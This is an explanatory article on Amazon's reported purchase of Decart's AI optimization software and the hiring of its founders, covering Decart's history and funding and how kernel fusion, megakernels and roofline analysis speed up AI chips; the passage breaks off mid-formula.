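# Amazon's purchase of Decart's AI optimization technology

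## What Amazon agreed to buy from Decart

Decart is an Israeli startup that develops software to make AI models run faster on a given chip. On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced that it would buy the technology behind this software, the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), and hire Decart's three founders, along with their researchers and engineers. Amazon did not disclose the price, but an unnamed source put it at about $7.5 billion. Since 2025, Decart's engineers have worked on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs and offers as an alternative to chips from Nvidia, the market leader. The purchase needs regulatory clearance before it can close, and regulators had not yet cleared it a week after the announcement.

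### The terms Amazon announced

Amazon is buying the proprietary technology behind DOS, according to a statement on its website that i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) quotes at some length. Dean Leitersdorf, Decart's chief executive, his brother Orian Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev, who founded the company in 2023, are joining Amazon with their team. *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, closely paraphrases the statement and gives the same details.

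Amazon's own wording describes a narrower deal than some press reports did. *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), published in the Israeli business daily Globes, reported that Amazon had agreed to acquire Decart itself. The difference matters in practice because the buyer of a company takes over everything the company owns and owes, including its products, contracts and debts, while a buyer of assets gets only what the contract lists.

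Amazon is apparently not buying Decart's AI models, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Matt Day of Bloomberg (cited in Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). The two newest are Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3 (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). Both are world models, which generate a scene or video that responds to the user while the model is running. Lucy 2.5 responds with very little delay and is for people who make video, while Oasis 3 produces training data for robots. Earlier versions of these products first brought Decart to public notice, so the exclusion is significant. Amazon's statement, as quoted in the press, mentions only the optimization technology, which is consistent with the Bloomberg source's account but does not confirm it.

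The price, about $7.5 billion, also comes from Bloomberg's source. Other outlets gave similar figures. i24NEWS cited the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026) credited Israeli media in general, and Globes reported more than $7.5 billion. None of the three named anyone who had seen the contract, and the reporters may well have talked to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The figure is consistent with The Wall Street Journal's October report of talks at around $7 billion, which Bishop recounted in *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart* (2026). Decart had earlier held talks with Nvidia and the AI company Anthropic, which were also potential buyers. The Israeli reports disagree on whether Amazon will pay in shares alone or partly in cash.

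Amazon gave no date for completing the purchase, according to *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ 共同創業者3人と研究陣も移籍* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The number of people who will move to Amazon is also unclear. i24NEWS put Decart's staff at about 100 and Globes wrote of hundreds of employees, but neither reported how many Amazon will take. Outsiders also cannot compare the price with Decart's sales, because Decart had not disclosed its revenue when Bishop wrote in October.

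According to i24NEWS, the deal is subject to customary closing conditions, including regulatory clearance. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) described it as still awaiting that clearance on 30 November. Decart owns DOS until the deal closes.

### Chips, kernels and compilers

DOS works in the layer between an AI model and the chip that runs it. The model might, for example, generate live video while a viewer steers the scene. At 25 frames a second, it has 40 milliseconds to produce each frame, and the picture stutters if a frame is late.

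Such a model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Engineers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it on a great many video clips and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch so that the output comes closer to real footage. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce output. Training a version of the model may take weeks, while inference continues for as long as anyone is watching. Only inference has to meet the 40-millisecond deadline. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding.

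An ordinary processor would be far too slow for this. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, with many small units that multiply and add in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best-known accelerators. Google has tensor processing units, or TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. According to Peddie, DOS helps models run efficiently on all three.

Software can determine whether the same chip runs the video fast enough. Deutscher gave the speed of Trainium3, the newest version customers could use in November 2026, as 2.52 petaflops, or 2,520 trillion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. That is about 100 trillion operations in the 40 milliseconds available for each frame. Suppose a frame requires 50 trillion. At full speed, the chip would finish it in 20 milliseconds. In practice, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time because the numbers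 they need are still on their way from memory. If the units are busy only a third of the time, the frame takes 60 milliseconds, which is too slow. Better software that keeps them busy two thirds of the time would cut that to 30 milliseconds, which is within the limit.

Much of that software consists of kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation of the model, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and spreads the work over many parts of the chip. A single frame may pass through hundreds of kernels in a row. Between kernels, the chip often writes its intermediate results to memory and then reads them back in. Engineers can avoid this extra step by merging neighbouring kernels into one, a technique called kernel fusion. Decart disclosed in July 2026 that a custom model it had developed with DOS uses kernel fusion, as Deutscher reported.

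Writing hundreds of kernels by hand for every model and chip would take too much work, so engineers also use a compiler, software that translates a model into instructions for a particular chip and improves it on the way. Amazon's compiler for Trainium, for example, can store the model's numbers in a shorter form, so the chip has less to fetch from memory for each frame. But because a compiler follows general rules, a specialist who knows the chip well can often write faster code for the few operations that take up most of the 40 milliseconds. Decart has written that DOS involves both tuning kernels and running models through "proprietary compilers". Deutscher found it unclear whether Decart means those compilers to replace the ones chipmakers supply.

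A kernel written for one maker's chip does not run on another's. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which also includes tools and libraries of ready-made kernels. A team whose video model meets its deadline on an Nvidia GPU most likely relies on CUDA code, its own or Nvidia's, that does not run on Trainium without changes. To use Amazon's chip, the team must redo that work or find software that does it for them. Peddie therefore saw Nvidia's advantage with developers as the target of the deal.

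### Trainium and Annapurna Labs

Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design arm. Annapurna was once an Israeli startup, like Decart, and Amazon bought it ten years ago for $375 million, according to Globes. Its engineers designed processors for cloud computing before they turned to AI. Globes reported that Amazon is buying Decart's technology through Annapurna and that Nafea Bshara, who heads engineering there, is leading the purchase. Amazon plans to use the technology in Trainium and in Inferentia, its chip line for inference.

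Despite its name, Trainium does inference as well as training. Customers rent time on it from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Trainium3 became available to them on 2 December 2025, when Amazon had installed it in only a few data centres, according to AWS vice president Dave Brown in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025). Decart was among the first to use it. About a week after the launch, CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future* reported that Decart's real-time video model was running four times faster on the new chip. CTech also counted Decart among Amazon's largest AI customers.

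More versions of the chip are on the way. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reported that Amazon presented Trainium3SR, a variant for inference with very short response times, at re:Invent 2026, the yearly AWS conference. Trainium3SR relies on SRAM, a small and very fast kind of memory inside the processor. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) described circuits that let Trainium4, the next full generation, work with four-bit numbers and still reach 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. In the video example, a four-bit number takes half as long to fetch from memory as an eight-bit one.

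Changes like these alter which kernels are fast, so engineers will have to rework code written for Trainium3 to make good use of Trainium4, and again for later chips. This is probably a large part of why Amazon wants Decart's engineers as well as their existing code.

### Amazon's stated reasons

Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models, chips and quantum computers, gave the company's explanation. His side of the company will use the technology. Xie and colleagues recounted that in December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna into a separate organization under DeSantis, which reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than to the head of AWS.

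"Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip," DeSantis said in the statement, which i24NEWS quoted. He expects more efficient computing to improve training, reinforcement learning and inference, and to give customers better models for less money. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts and strengthening whatever worked. The model uses inference to make those attempts, so a faster kernel also speeds up this kind of training.

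Faster processing would save customers money. If further tuning cut the time per video frame from 30 milliseconds to 20, one chip could serve two viewers within the 40-millisecond limit, halving the chip cost per viewer.

DeSantis also praised Decart's people. He said Amazon had known from the first joint projects that Decart was "the kind of technologically fearless team" that would push Amazon's own efforts further. Dean Leitersdorf said that Amazon's scale, customers and infrastructure would let his team pursue its mission faster than it could alone. Companies say such things about most deals, and none of the remarks the press quoted includes a figure for how much faster or cheaper DOS makes anything on Trainium. DeSantis's argument would apply to any good optimization software, so it doesn't explain why Amazon should pay billions for Decart's when it already has its own compiler and in-house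 engineers who know the chip well.

Amazon's plans for selling the chip suggest a more specific reason. In a September 2026 talk on the history of the company's chips, DeSantis said each generation began with a customer workload that needed something better (Amazon, 2026). Because Amazon delivers the hardware through its cloud, he said, customers get the benefit simply by starting a rented machine. That works as long as the chips are in Amazon's own data centres. But Jassy has since told investors that Amazon will begin selling Trainium3 to outside buyers next year, according to Xie and colleagues. A buyer that installs the chips in its own building will have to get its models running well on them, perhaps after years of working only with CUDA. Peddie also said that the ease of using Trainium's software matters much more once the chips leave AWS data centres.

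## How Decart grew from chip tuning to a $4 billion company

Decart earned its first income by making other companies' GPUs run faster. It then became known for a free video game generated by AI, and in 2025 its chief executive said it aimed to build a consumer app for a billion people. By May 2026 the company was describing itself as a builder of AI infrastructure. Decart says the optimization software that Amazon now wants paid for most of this work.

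### The founders

Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev met in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's technological intelligence corps. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, traced their partnership to a chance hallway conversation in mid-2021. By age 23, while still serving, Leitersdorf had earned a doctorate in computer science at the Technion, Israel's best-known technical university. His thesis won first place at the leading conference on distributed computing, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Decart*. Distributed computing is the study of how to split one job across many machines, which is the central difficulty in training a large AI model.

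Shalev came to computing late. Brandwein (2026) wrote in *From Bnei Brak yeshiva to a $7.5 billion exit* that he grew up in an ultra-Orthodox family of eight children and attended a religious school that left him with almost no grounding in subjects such as mathematics and English. He later took the school-leaving exams he had missed and began an accounting course, but dropped it to join the army. He started there with a class in software testing and stayed for almost 14 years. Contrary Research wrote that he built and led large AI infrastructure projects during his service.

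In August 2023, Leitersdorf, who had gone to Singapore for postdoctoral research, phoned Shalev and said they had to be part of the AI boom. They registered the company the following month.

Sources disagree on whether Decart had two founders or three. Decart's (2024) press release named only Dean Leitersdorf and Shalev, as did Sequoia, its first large investor. Calcalist's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* still named only those two in May 2026. Three months later, Contrary Research added Leitersdorf's younger brother Orian, the chief scientist, who broke Dean's record as the youngest person to earn a Technion doctorate. Amazon's announcement also listed three founders, as did the Globes reporter גלעד (2026) in *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים*. The likely explanation is that Orian joined the founding team after Dean and Shalev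 started the company, according to Brandwein and to שחף and ליאור (2026) in *וואו" של מאסק ו-7.5 מיליארד מאמזון*.

### Early income from GPU software

Zeev Ventures, Oren Zeev's fund, made the first investment in Decart in September 2023, according to Decart's release. Contrary Research dated a first round of $3 million to that December, but this is probably the same investment, since The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* also dated Zeev's to September.

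In *Decart’s Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, a November 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Leitersdorf explained that the founders had considered designing a chip to compete with Nvidia's, building a cloud to compete with AWS, or creating a new kind of entertainment with AI. They chose entertainment, with the chip a strong second. But they first sold software for companies that already had GPUs.

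Part of Decart's job was to keep training runs from failing. Training a large model ties up many machines for days, and a fault in one of them can stop the rest. Leitersdorf said that runs on most rented clusters crashed every few hours, often without a useful error message. In one example he gave, dust on a cable between two machines brought down a third. Decart's engineers kept a list of such faults that grew to about 200 pages. They also rewrote the code that ran on the chips. Leitersdorf said that the two kinds of work together let Decart train its first video model in 20 hours, compared with what he said was about two weeks at other good laboratories.

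Decart licensed the software to AI laboratories and, Calcalist reported, to cloud providers in deals worth several million dollars each. It has not named these customers. In its October 2024 release, the company said it had become profitable within months of launching and had earned "millions in revenue". A few weeks later, Calcalist's *Decart raises $25 million, surges to $500 million valuation* cited it as a startup whose valuation had jumped before it had meaningful revenue. Both descriptions could be fair. Decart had 25 employees at the time, so a few million dollars might have covered its costs, but would be very little revenue for a company valued at $500 million.

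### The Oasis game

Decart worked in secret until 31 October 2024. That day it announced $21 million in seed funding, led by Sequoia, and released Oasis, a free browser game that looked much like Minecraft. Decart partnered on Oasis with Etched, a startup designing a chip for the type of model behind the game.

An ordinary video game runs on a game engine, a program that tracks where everything is, applies the rules and draws the picture. Oasis had no engine. When a player pressed the key to walk forward, the model used that key press and the frames it had recently generated to produce the most likely next frame. It repeated this 20 times a second, adding each new frame to the recent ones. If the player hit a block, the block broke because that was what usually happened in the model's training videos.

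Decart and Etched's *Oasis* (2024) described how each frame was generated. One neural network compressed the earlier frames into a much smaller set of numbers. The new frame began as random noise in the same compressed form, and a second network gradually removed the noise, guided by the earlier frames and the player's input. The first network then turned the result back into a picture.

To learn this, the model needed recordings of play that showed which key the player had pressed at each moment, but ordinary gameplay videos lack that information. Leitersdorf said that Decart's staff played for a while and recorded their own key presses. Decart trained a small model on these recordings to infer the key presses from the picture, then used it to label the rest of the videos.

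Because each frame depended on the ones before it, a small flaw could grow until it ruined the picture. According to *No Game Engine Required*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the engineers therefore added noise to the earlier frames during training so that the model learned to produce a good picture from slightly damaged ones.

The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Genie 2* that players who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would find a completely new world when they looked back. Oasis stored no map, so it could not restore a landscape that had left the recent frames. Players could also dig a hole under their feet without falling in. In a reply that TechSpot quoted, Decart called the game "mainly a showcase" for generating content in real time. Mulligan (2024), in *This AI-generated version of Minecraft may represent the future of real-time video*,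 reported that Decart and Etched regarded it as a proof of concept.

Oasis did prove that Decart could generate video quickly. At 20 frames a second, the model had 50 milliseconds for each frame, and Decart reported that it took 47 on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, at a low resolution. Similar video models needed 10 to 20 seconds to produce one second of video. Decart and Etched said the model had to be more than 100 times faster, but those times imply a factor of only 10 to 20, unless the number of GPUs accounts for the rest. Decart attributed much of the gain to the optimization software it had developed over the previous year, because most publicly available kernels suited language models and worked poorly for video. Leitersdorf added that the software would not have been enough without changes to the model itself.

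The game had a million users in just over three days, according to Decart. In December, seven weeks after the launch, the company announced that it had raised another $32 million, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, and said it would concentrate on new models and consumer products. SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024) described the game as Decart's main focus and the optimization software as its other product. During the earlier seed round, about half of the investors the founders approached had praised the technology but said they did not understand what the final product would be, Contrary Research reported.

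### From Mirage to Lucy

Decart's next model, Mirage, came out in mid-2025. A user could give it a film clip or a live camera feed and describe a style, and the model redrew every frame to match. Leitersdorf showed it to a Fortune reporter over Zoom, turning a Sabrina Carpenter music video into a snowy cartoon and himself into a Lego man (Garfinkle, 2025, *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

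"We're here to build a billion-user consumer app," Leitersdorf said in the same interview. He argued that chatbots and AI agents were already changing how people look things up, shop and communicate online, but had hardly touched entertainment, which he thought accounted for more than half of the internet. He wanted Decart to become a trillion-dollar company.

In the same month, Calcalist's *Decart hits $3.1 billion valuation on $100 million raise* quoted Leitersdorf as saying that GPU acceleration was bringing in tens of millions of dollars. He called Mirage, Decart's live video product, a second source of revenue, but the company was still preparing to launch it to customers. He expected significant sales within months. Its intended customers were companies in gaming, film, real estate and education.

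Streamers have used Lucy, the successor to Mirage, to change their appearance while on air, but most of the uses Decart describes are commercial. SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026) gave the example of a department store mirror that shows shoppers in clothes they have not put on. Leitersdorf had described a similar mirror on the Sequoia podcast in 2024, which would show you holding a sword if you asked for one. Decart trained Lucy on the model's own flawed output so that it could correct mistakes early, before they grew as they had in Oasis.

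Since December 2025, AWS customers have been able to use Decart's video models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Decart also sells access directly, by the second. In August 2026, Contrary Research listed a price of two cents a second, or $72 an hour, for live editing with Lucy 2.5, the version released in July. A year earlier, Decart had said that generating an hour of video cost less than 25 cents. If Lucy 2.5 costs a similar amount to run, the price leaves a very large margin, but the 25-cent figure was the company's own and was for older models.

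Oasis also became a product for businesses. Version 2.0, from September 2025, was still for gaming and changed the look of whole Minecraft worlds during play. Oasis 3, which Decart released in June 2026, generates street scenes as several cameras on a car would see them, so that developers can test self-driving vehicles in rare and dangerous situations. In tests that Contrary Research described, a New York street gradually turned into a generic Western city and cars drove through objects instead of hitting them. Such faults were amusing in a free game but are serious in a simulator meant to test whether a car is safe. Contrary Research also noted that Decart had never made money from its consumer products.

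### Nvidia's investment and the turn to infrastructure

On 18 May 2026, Decart announced $300 million in new funding, led by the venture capital firm Radical Ventures. In its statement, Decart no longer mentioned a billion-user app. It wrote that it was building "the infrastructure layer" for AI systems that respond quickly, and listed DOS ahead of its two families of models. DOS was by then the name of the software Decart had been licensing since the beginning. The company released a new version, DOS 2.0, the same day and offered it for language models and AI agents as well as video, a much larger market than live video alone.

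Nvidia was among the new investors, but Decart did not say how much Nvidia invested. The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M* compared the investment with many others Nvidia had made that year, in which Nvidia bought a stake in a startup, the startup committed to using Nvidia's GPUs for years, and some of the money returned to Nvidia as sales. Decart fits this pattern awkwardly because its software also helps customers run their models on chips from Google and Amazon. No source reports that Decart made such a commitment.

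Amazon took part as a customer, and Decart did not list it among the investors. In the statement, Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs, who later led the purchase, called Decart "technologically fearless". DeSantis used the same words in November when he announced the deal.

### Five funding rounds

Decart had raised a total of $456 million by May 2026, according to Contrary Research, and the rounds below add up to the same amount. Dates from October 2024 on are when the rounds were announced.

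| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $3 million | Not reported | Not reported; Zeev Ventures was the first investor | Contrary Research, Decart |
| 31 October 2024 | $21 million | $100 million | Sequoia Capital | Decart, Calcalist |
| 19 December 2024 | $32 million | $500 million | Benchmark | Decart, SiliconANGLE |
| 7 August 2025 | $100 million | $3.1 billion | None named at the time | Garfinkle, Calcalist |
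| 18 May 2026 | $300 million | Nearly $4 billion | Radical Ventures | Decart, SiliconANGLE |

A few details are uncertain. Contrary Research reported that Sequoia, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures jointly led the August 2025 round, but Garfinkle and Calcalist listed them only as participants. The Next Web reported that the Benchmark-led round came four months after the seed round, but the two were announced seven weeks apart. The May 2026 valuation comes from press reports because Decart did not publish one.

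Decart's valuation rose most between December 2024 and August 2025, growing sixfold. The next increase, to nearly $4 billion in May, was much smaller. If that figure includes the $300 million raised in the round, as such figures usually do, investors valued the existing business at no more than about $3.7 billion, at most a fifth more than in August. Amazon's reported price six months later was almost twice the May valuation, apparently for only part of the company.

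### What is known of the revenue

Decart has never published accounts. In May 2026 it said it was earning "significant revenue" from DOS contracts with cloud providers and AI labs, but gave no figure.

The most specific statement about revenue is still Leitersdorf's from August 2025, that GPU acceleration was generating tens of millions of dollars. He did not say whether this was per year or in total. Technion's *Meet The First AI Unicorn In Israel!* (2025) repeated the claim, but the university was celebrating a graduate's success and is not an independent source. Contrary Research estimated revenue at the time of that round at only $1 million to $10 million, without explaining its method.

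Calcalist reported that Decart was covering tens of millions of dollars in computing costs from revenue and had used less than $10 million of its investors' money. If so, its revenue must have been above Contrary Research's range, at least in total since its founding. But the spending figures also come from Decart, so they show only that its statements are consistent with one another.

Either way, investors in August 2025 were paying mostly for expected growth. A $3.1 billion valuation would be about 100 times annual sales if revenue was $30 million a year, and 310 times at the top of Contrary Research's range.

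## How software gets more work out of an AI chip

An accelerator runs well below its advertised speed partly because its arithmetic units have to wait for numbers from memory, as in the earlier video example. They are also idle while another chip finishes its share of a calculation, and during the short gap between one kernel and the next. Optimization software shortens these pauses.

Engineers often express the result as Model FLOPS Utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into calculations the model needs. Calculations repeated only because the software didn't keep an earlier result do not count. In the video example, the MFU is 33% if the chip produces a frame in 60 milliseconds and 66% if it takes 30. AWS claims an MFU of about 60% for training on Trainium3 with carefully written kernels, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025).

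Some tasks need so much data for each calculation that no program could keep the arithmetic units busy, so a low MFU does not always mean the software is inefficient.

### The roofline calculation

Engineers can work out the limit in advance from a task's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from its main memory. On most accelerators that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. The rule, known as the roofline model, is:

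attainable rate = the smaller of *peak rate* and *memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity*

On a graph, the attainable rate climbs with arithmetic intensity until it meets the flat roof of the peak rate.

For Trainium3, AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives a peak of 2.52 petaflops in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes a second. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives a break-even point of about 514 operations per byte. Work that does fewer operations per byte is limited by memory rather than arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, the peak is 671 teraflops and the break-even point drops to about 137. *Trainium3 Architecture* also lists a bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes a second, but *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* lists 4.7, which would raise the FP8 break-even point to about 536.

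Generating text for one user comes nowhere near either figure. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set by training. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each byte it reads. At 2 operations per byte, a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes a second supports only 9.8 trillion operations a second, or about 0.4% of the peak, so faster arithmetic units would make no difference. In *AutoMegaKernel*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) express the same limit as a minimum time per token, equal to the size of the weights divided by the memory bandwidth. A model with 49 gigabytes of weights would need at least 10 milliseconds per token on Trainium3.

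Training and video generation are different because the chip handles many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them. With 257 tokens, it does 514 operations per byte of weights and reaches the break-even point. Video models divide the picture into far more tokens than that. *Difflet* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran image and video models with up to 32,800 visual tokens on Trainium2, the previous generation of the chip. Such models can in principle run near the chip's peak, but their intermediate results are also large, and moving them to memory and back can undo the advantage.

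### Speed per user and total throughput

A text service can raise its arithmetic intensity by processing many users' requests together in a batch. The chip fetches a weight and applies it to every user's next token before fetching another. With a hundred users in the batch, the intensity is 200 operations per byte of weights.

Each user also adds data that the others cannot share. This data, called the KV cache, holds the model's intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and the chip rereads all of it for every new token. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) reports a cache of about half a gigabyte for an 8,000-token conversation with the company's coding model.

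The table below applies these numbers to the imaginary 49-gigabyte model on a Trainium3 chip. It assumes that the memory runs at its full 4.9 terabytes a second and that each user has a half-gigabyte cache.

| Users | Data read for each token | Time per token | Tokens a second per user | Total tokens a second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 GB | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 | 0.4% |
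| 16 | 57 GB | 11.6 ms | 86 | 1,375 | 5% |
| 64 | 81 GB | 16.5 ms | 60 | 3,872 | 15% |
| 190 | 144 GB | 29.4 ms | 34 | 6,465 | 25% |

The chip produces 65 times as much text with 190 users as with one, but each user gets it at about a third of the speed. Those 190 users fill the chip's 144 gigabytes of memory, so this model never reaches the break-even point on one chip. A model with smaller caches could pass that point, after which adding users would slow everyone down roughly in proportion.

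Cohere's measurements show a steeper trade-off. On one Nvidia H100, its North Mini Code model produced 291 tokens a second for one user, 423 in total for two and 553 for four, so each of the four users got 138. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, about 3.3 billion out of 30 billion. Different users' tokens use different weights, so the chip has to fetch more of them as the batch grows.

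The seller of a text service can choose a point on this curve. A seller of live video has less choice, because the tokens in a single viewer's frame may already keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. If one frame takes 20 milliseconds with those units fully busy, two viewers' frames take about 40 milliseconds, however the software groups them. Software can then speed up the work only by using the chip better within each frame.

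### Kernel fusion

Fusing two kernels keeps the intermediate result on the chip, which can shift the bottleneck from memory to arithmetic. Suppose the video model has 10 gigabytes of weights, and its kernels write out and read back 150 gigabytes of intermediate results for each frame. The 50 trillion operations work out to about 310 per byte moved, which is below the break-even point, and moving the data takes 33 milliseconds. If fusion halves the intermediate traffic, moving the data takes 17 milliseconds, and the arithmetic, at 20 milliseconds, becomes the bottleneck.

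The best-known fused kernel is for attention, the step in which a model scores how relevant each token is to every other token and then mixes their contents in proportion to the scores. With 32,800 tokens, each attention step produces more than a billion scores, far too many to fit in the fast SRAM inside the processor. Programs used to write the whole table of scores to HBM and read it back. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a kernel that works through the table in small tiles. It keeps a running total for each token and adjusts it as new scores come in, so it never has to store the full table. In a test with the language model GPT-2, this cut HBM traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The kernel did more arithmetic because it recalculated some scores instead of storing them, but it still ran much faster.

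The same idea works on Amazon's chips. Ma and colleagues used a fused attention kernel from AWS on Trainium2 with five image and video models, all of which make pictures by removing noise in steps. Each step ran 1.2 to 4.3 times faster than with the standard attention code in the same framework. With 32,800 visual tokens, only the fused version compiled.

Fusion can also make the work slower. *NeuronMLP* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes fusing two large multiplications on first-generation Trainium, the second of which uses the result of the first. The initial fused kernel calculated each piece of the first result when the second multiplication needed it. Each piece was needed 16 times and was recalculated every time, so the fused kernel took 18.06 milliseconds, against 1.57 for two separate kernels. A better design keeps a strip of the first result in SRAM until the second multiplication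 has finished with it. Across a range of input lengths, this version moved an average of 2.47 gigabytes, compared with 6.52 for separate kernels, raised MFU from 65% to 85% and ran 1.35 times faster.

A fused kernel suits one generation of chip, so engineers have to redesign it for the next. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues did so for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in *FlashAttention-4*. In a post on the paper, they explained that the rate of matrix multiplication rose from 1 to 2.25 petaflops between the H100 and the Blackwell B200, while the number of units that calculate exponentials, which attention also needs, stayed the same. The old kernel would have left the faster units idle while the slower ones finished. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) wrote a kernel that ran 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases, mainly because they removed corrections and divisions from the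 innermost loop. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* also reports that their version was 1.5% slower in one of the four types of calculation they tested.

### Whole-model kernels

Ordinary fusion joins two or three operations. Since 2025, several groups have fused an entire model into one kernel, called a megakernel, which starts once and keeps running on the chip until it has produced the next token.

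Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that normally runs as about a hundred kernels per token. They found that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, used at most half of the H100's memory bandwidth when generating text for one user. Much of the loss occurred between kernels. A GPU consists of many small processors, and a new kernel cannot start until they have all finished the previous one. If a kernel has 512 pieces of work for 148 processors, three full rounds leave 68 pieces, and 80 processors are idle in the last round. Starting a kernel takes another one or two microseconds, and the kernel cannot begin to fetch its weights until then. Spector and colleagues estimated that if these delays added up to 5 microseconds per kernel, they would cut the model's maximum speed on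 the H100 from about 1,350 tokens a second to 770.

Their megakernel gives each processor a list of tasks in advance. When a task finishes, it adds one to a counter in memory, and a task that depends on it starts once the counter reaches a set value. A processor therefore waits only for the results it needs. It can also fetch the weights for its next task while it finishes the current one. The megakernel used 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times faster than SGLang.

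Some delays remained. On the newer B200, generating a token took about 600 microseconds, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. Of those, 250 were spent passing intermediate results between tasks through the GPU's main memory, and 30 were spent waiting for weights. The transfers happen one after another because each operation depends on the one before it.

Writing such a kernel by hand takes a lot of skill. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that does it automatically. On Nvidia's older A100, the compiler cut the time per token for the language model Qwen3-8B from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds. Reading the weights alone takes at least 10 milliseconds. Across five models and three generations of GPU, single-user generation ran between 1.0 and 1.7 times as fast as with the best existing software, so in some cases the megakernel gained nothing. The gains were largest for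 small models on new GPUs, where the work itself takes less time and the gaps between kernels make up more of the total.

Cohere built a complete server around a hand-written megakernel. For one user, it reached 292 tokens a second, or 62% of what the memory bandwidth allows, while vLLM reached 185. That made it 1.58 times as fast as vLLM, but with eight users and real requests the ratio fell to between 1.25 and 1.41. One reason is that Cohere's server still uses ordinary kernels to read a new user's prompt, and it stops generating text for everyone else while it does so.

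A model can run faster with several megakernels, or none, than with one. In *One Megakernel is Not Enough*, Nvidia engineers Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan (2026) tested two speech models and Llama-3.2-1B and found that the best number of megakernels ranged from zero to four. For one speech model with a batch of 32, three megakernels produced the first sound in a quarter of the time ordinary kernels took, and 21% sooner than a single megakernel. For the other, four megakernels were best up to a batch of 32, but ordinary kernels were better from 48 upwards. A megakernel adds a fixed overhead, about a millisecond in these tests, and the time it saves can shrink as each kernel has more work to do.

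All the operations in a megakernel must also share the same settings, such as how many threads, or parallel strands of work, run together. A setting that suits one operation can leave another short of registers, the tiny stores that hold the numbers a processor is using. Numbers that don't fit go to slower memory. In Llama-3.2-1B, this made the layers that read the prompt about 15% slower.

The design also depends on the hardware. *Fleet* (2026) notes that earlier megakernels assume a GPU with one shared cache, and proposes a different scheduling method for chips made of several dies, each with its own cache. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) suggests that megakernels would be a poor fit for Apple's chips, because Apple's public programming tools offer no way to make all parts of a running kernel wait for each other, and its software already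 hides most of the delay from starting kernels. The paper tested this on only one part of one model, on one chip.

None of these speedups was achieved on Trainium. Ma and colleagues reported that each component of a video model, such as the network that removes noise, already runs as one compiled program there. That probably leaves fewer launches to eliminate than on a GPU, though the arithmetic units can still be idle while the program runs.

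### Keeping data in SRAM

Trainium3 has 256 megabytes of main SRAM, divided among eight cores, and almost 600 times as much HBM. Engineers therefore cut large tables of numbers into blocks and try to use each block as many times as possible before it has to leave the SRAM.

Song and colleagues derived a formula for how much this helps in their pair of multiplications. If *B* is the number of rows the kernel works on at a time, *r* the width of the intermediate table and *s* the number of bytes per value, then:

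arithmetic intensity = 2*r* / (*s* × (1 + *r*/*B*))

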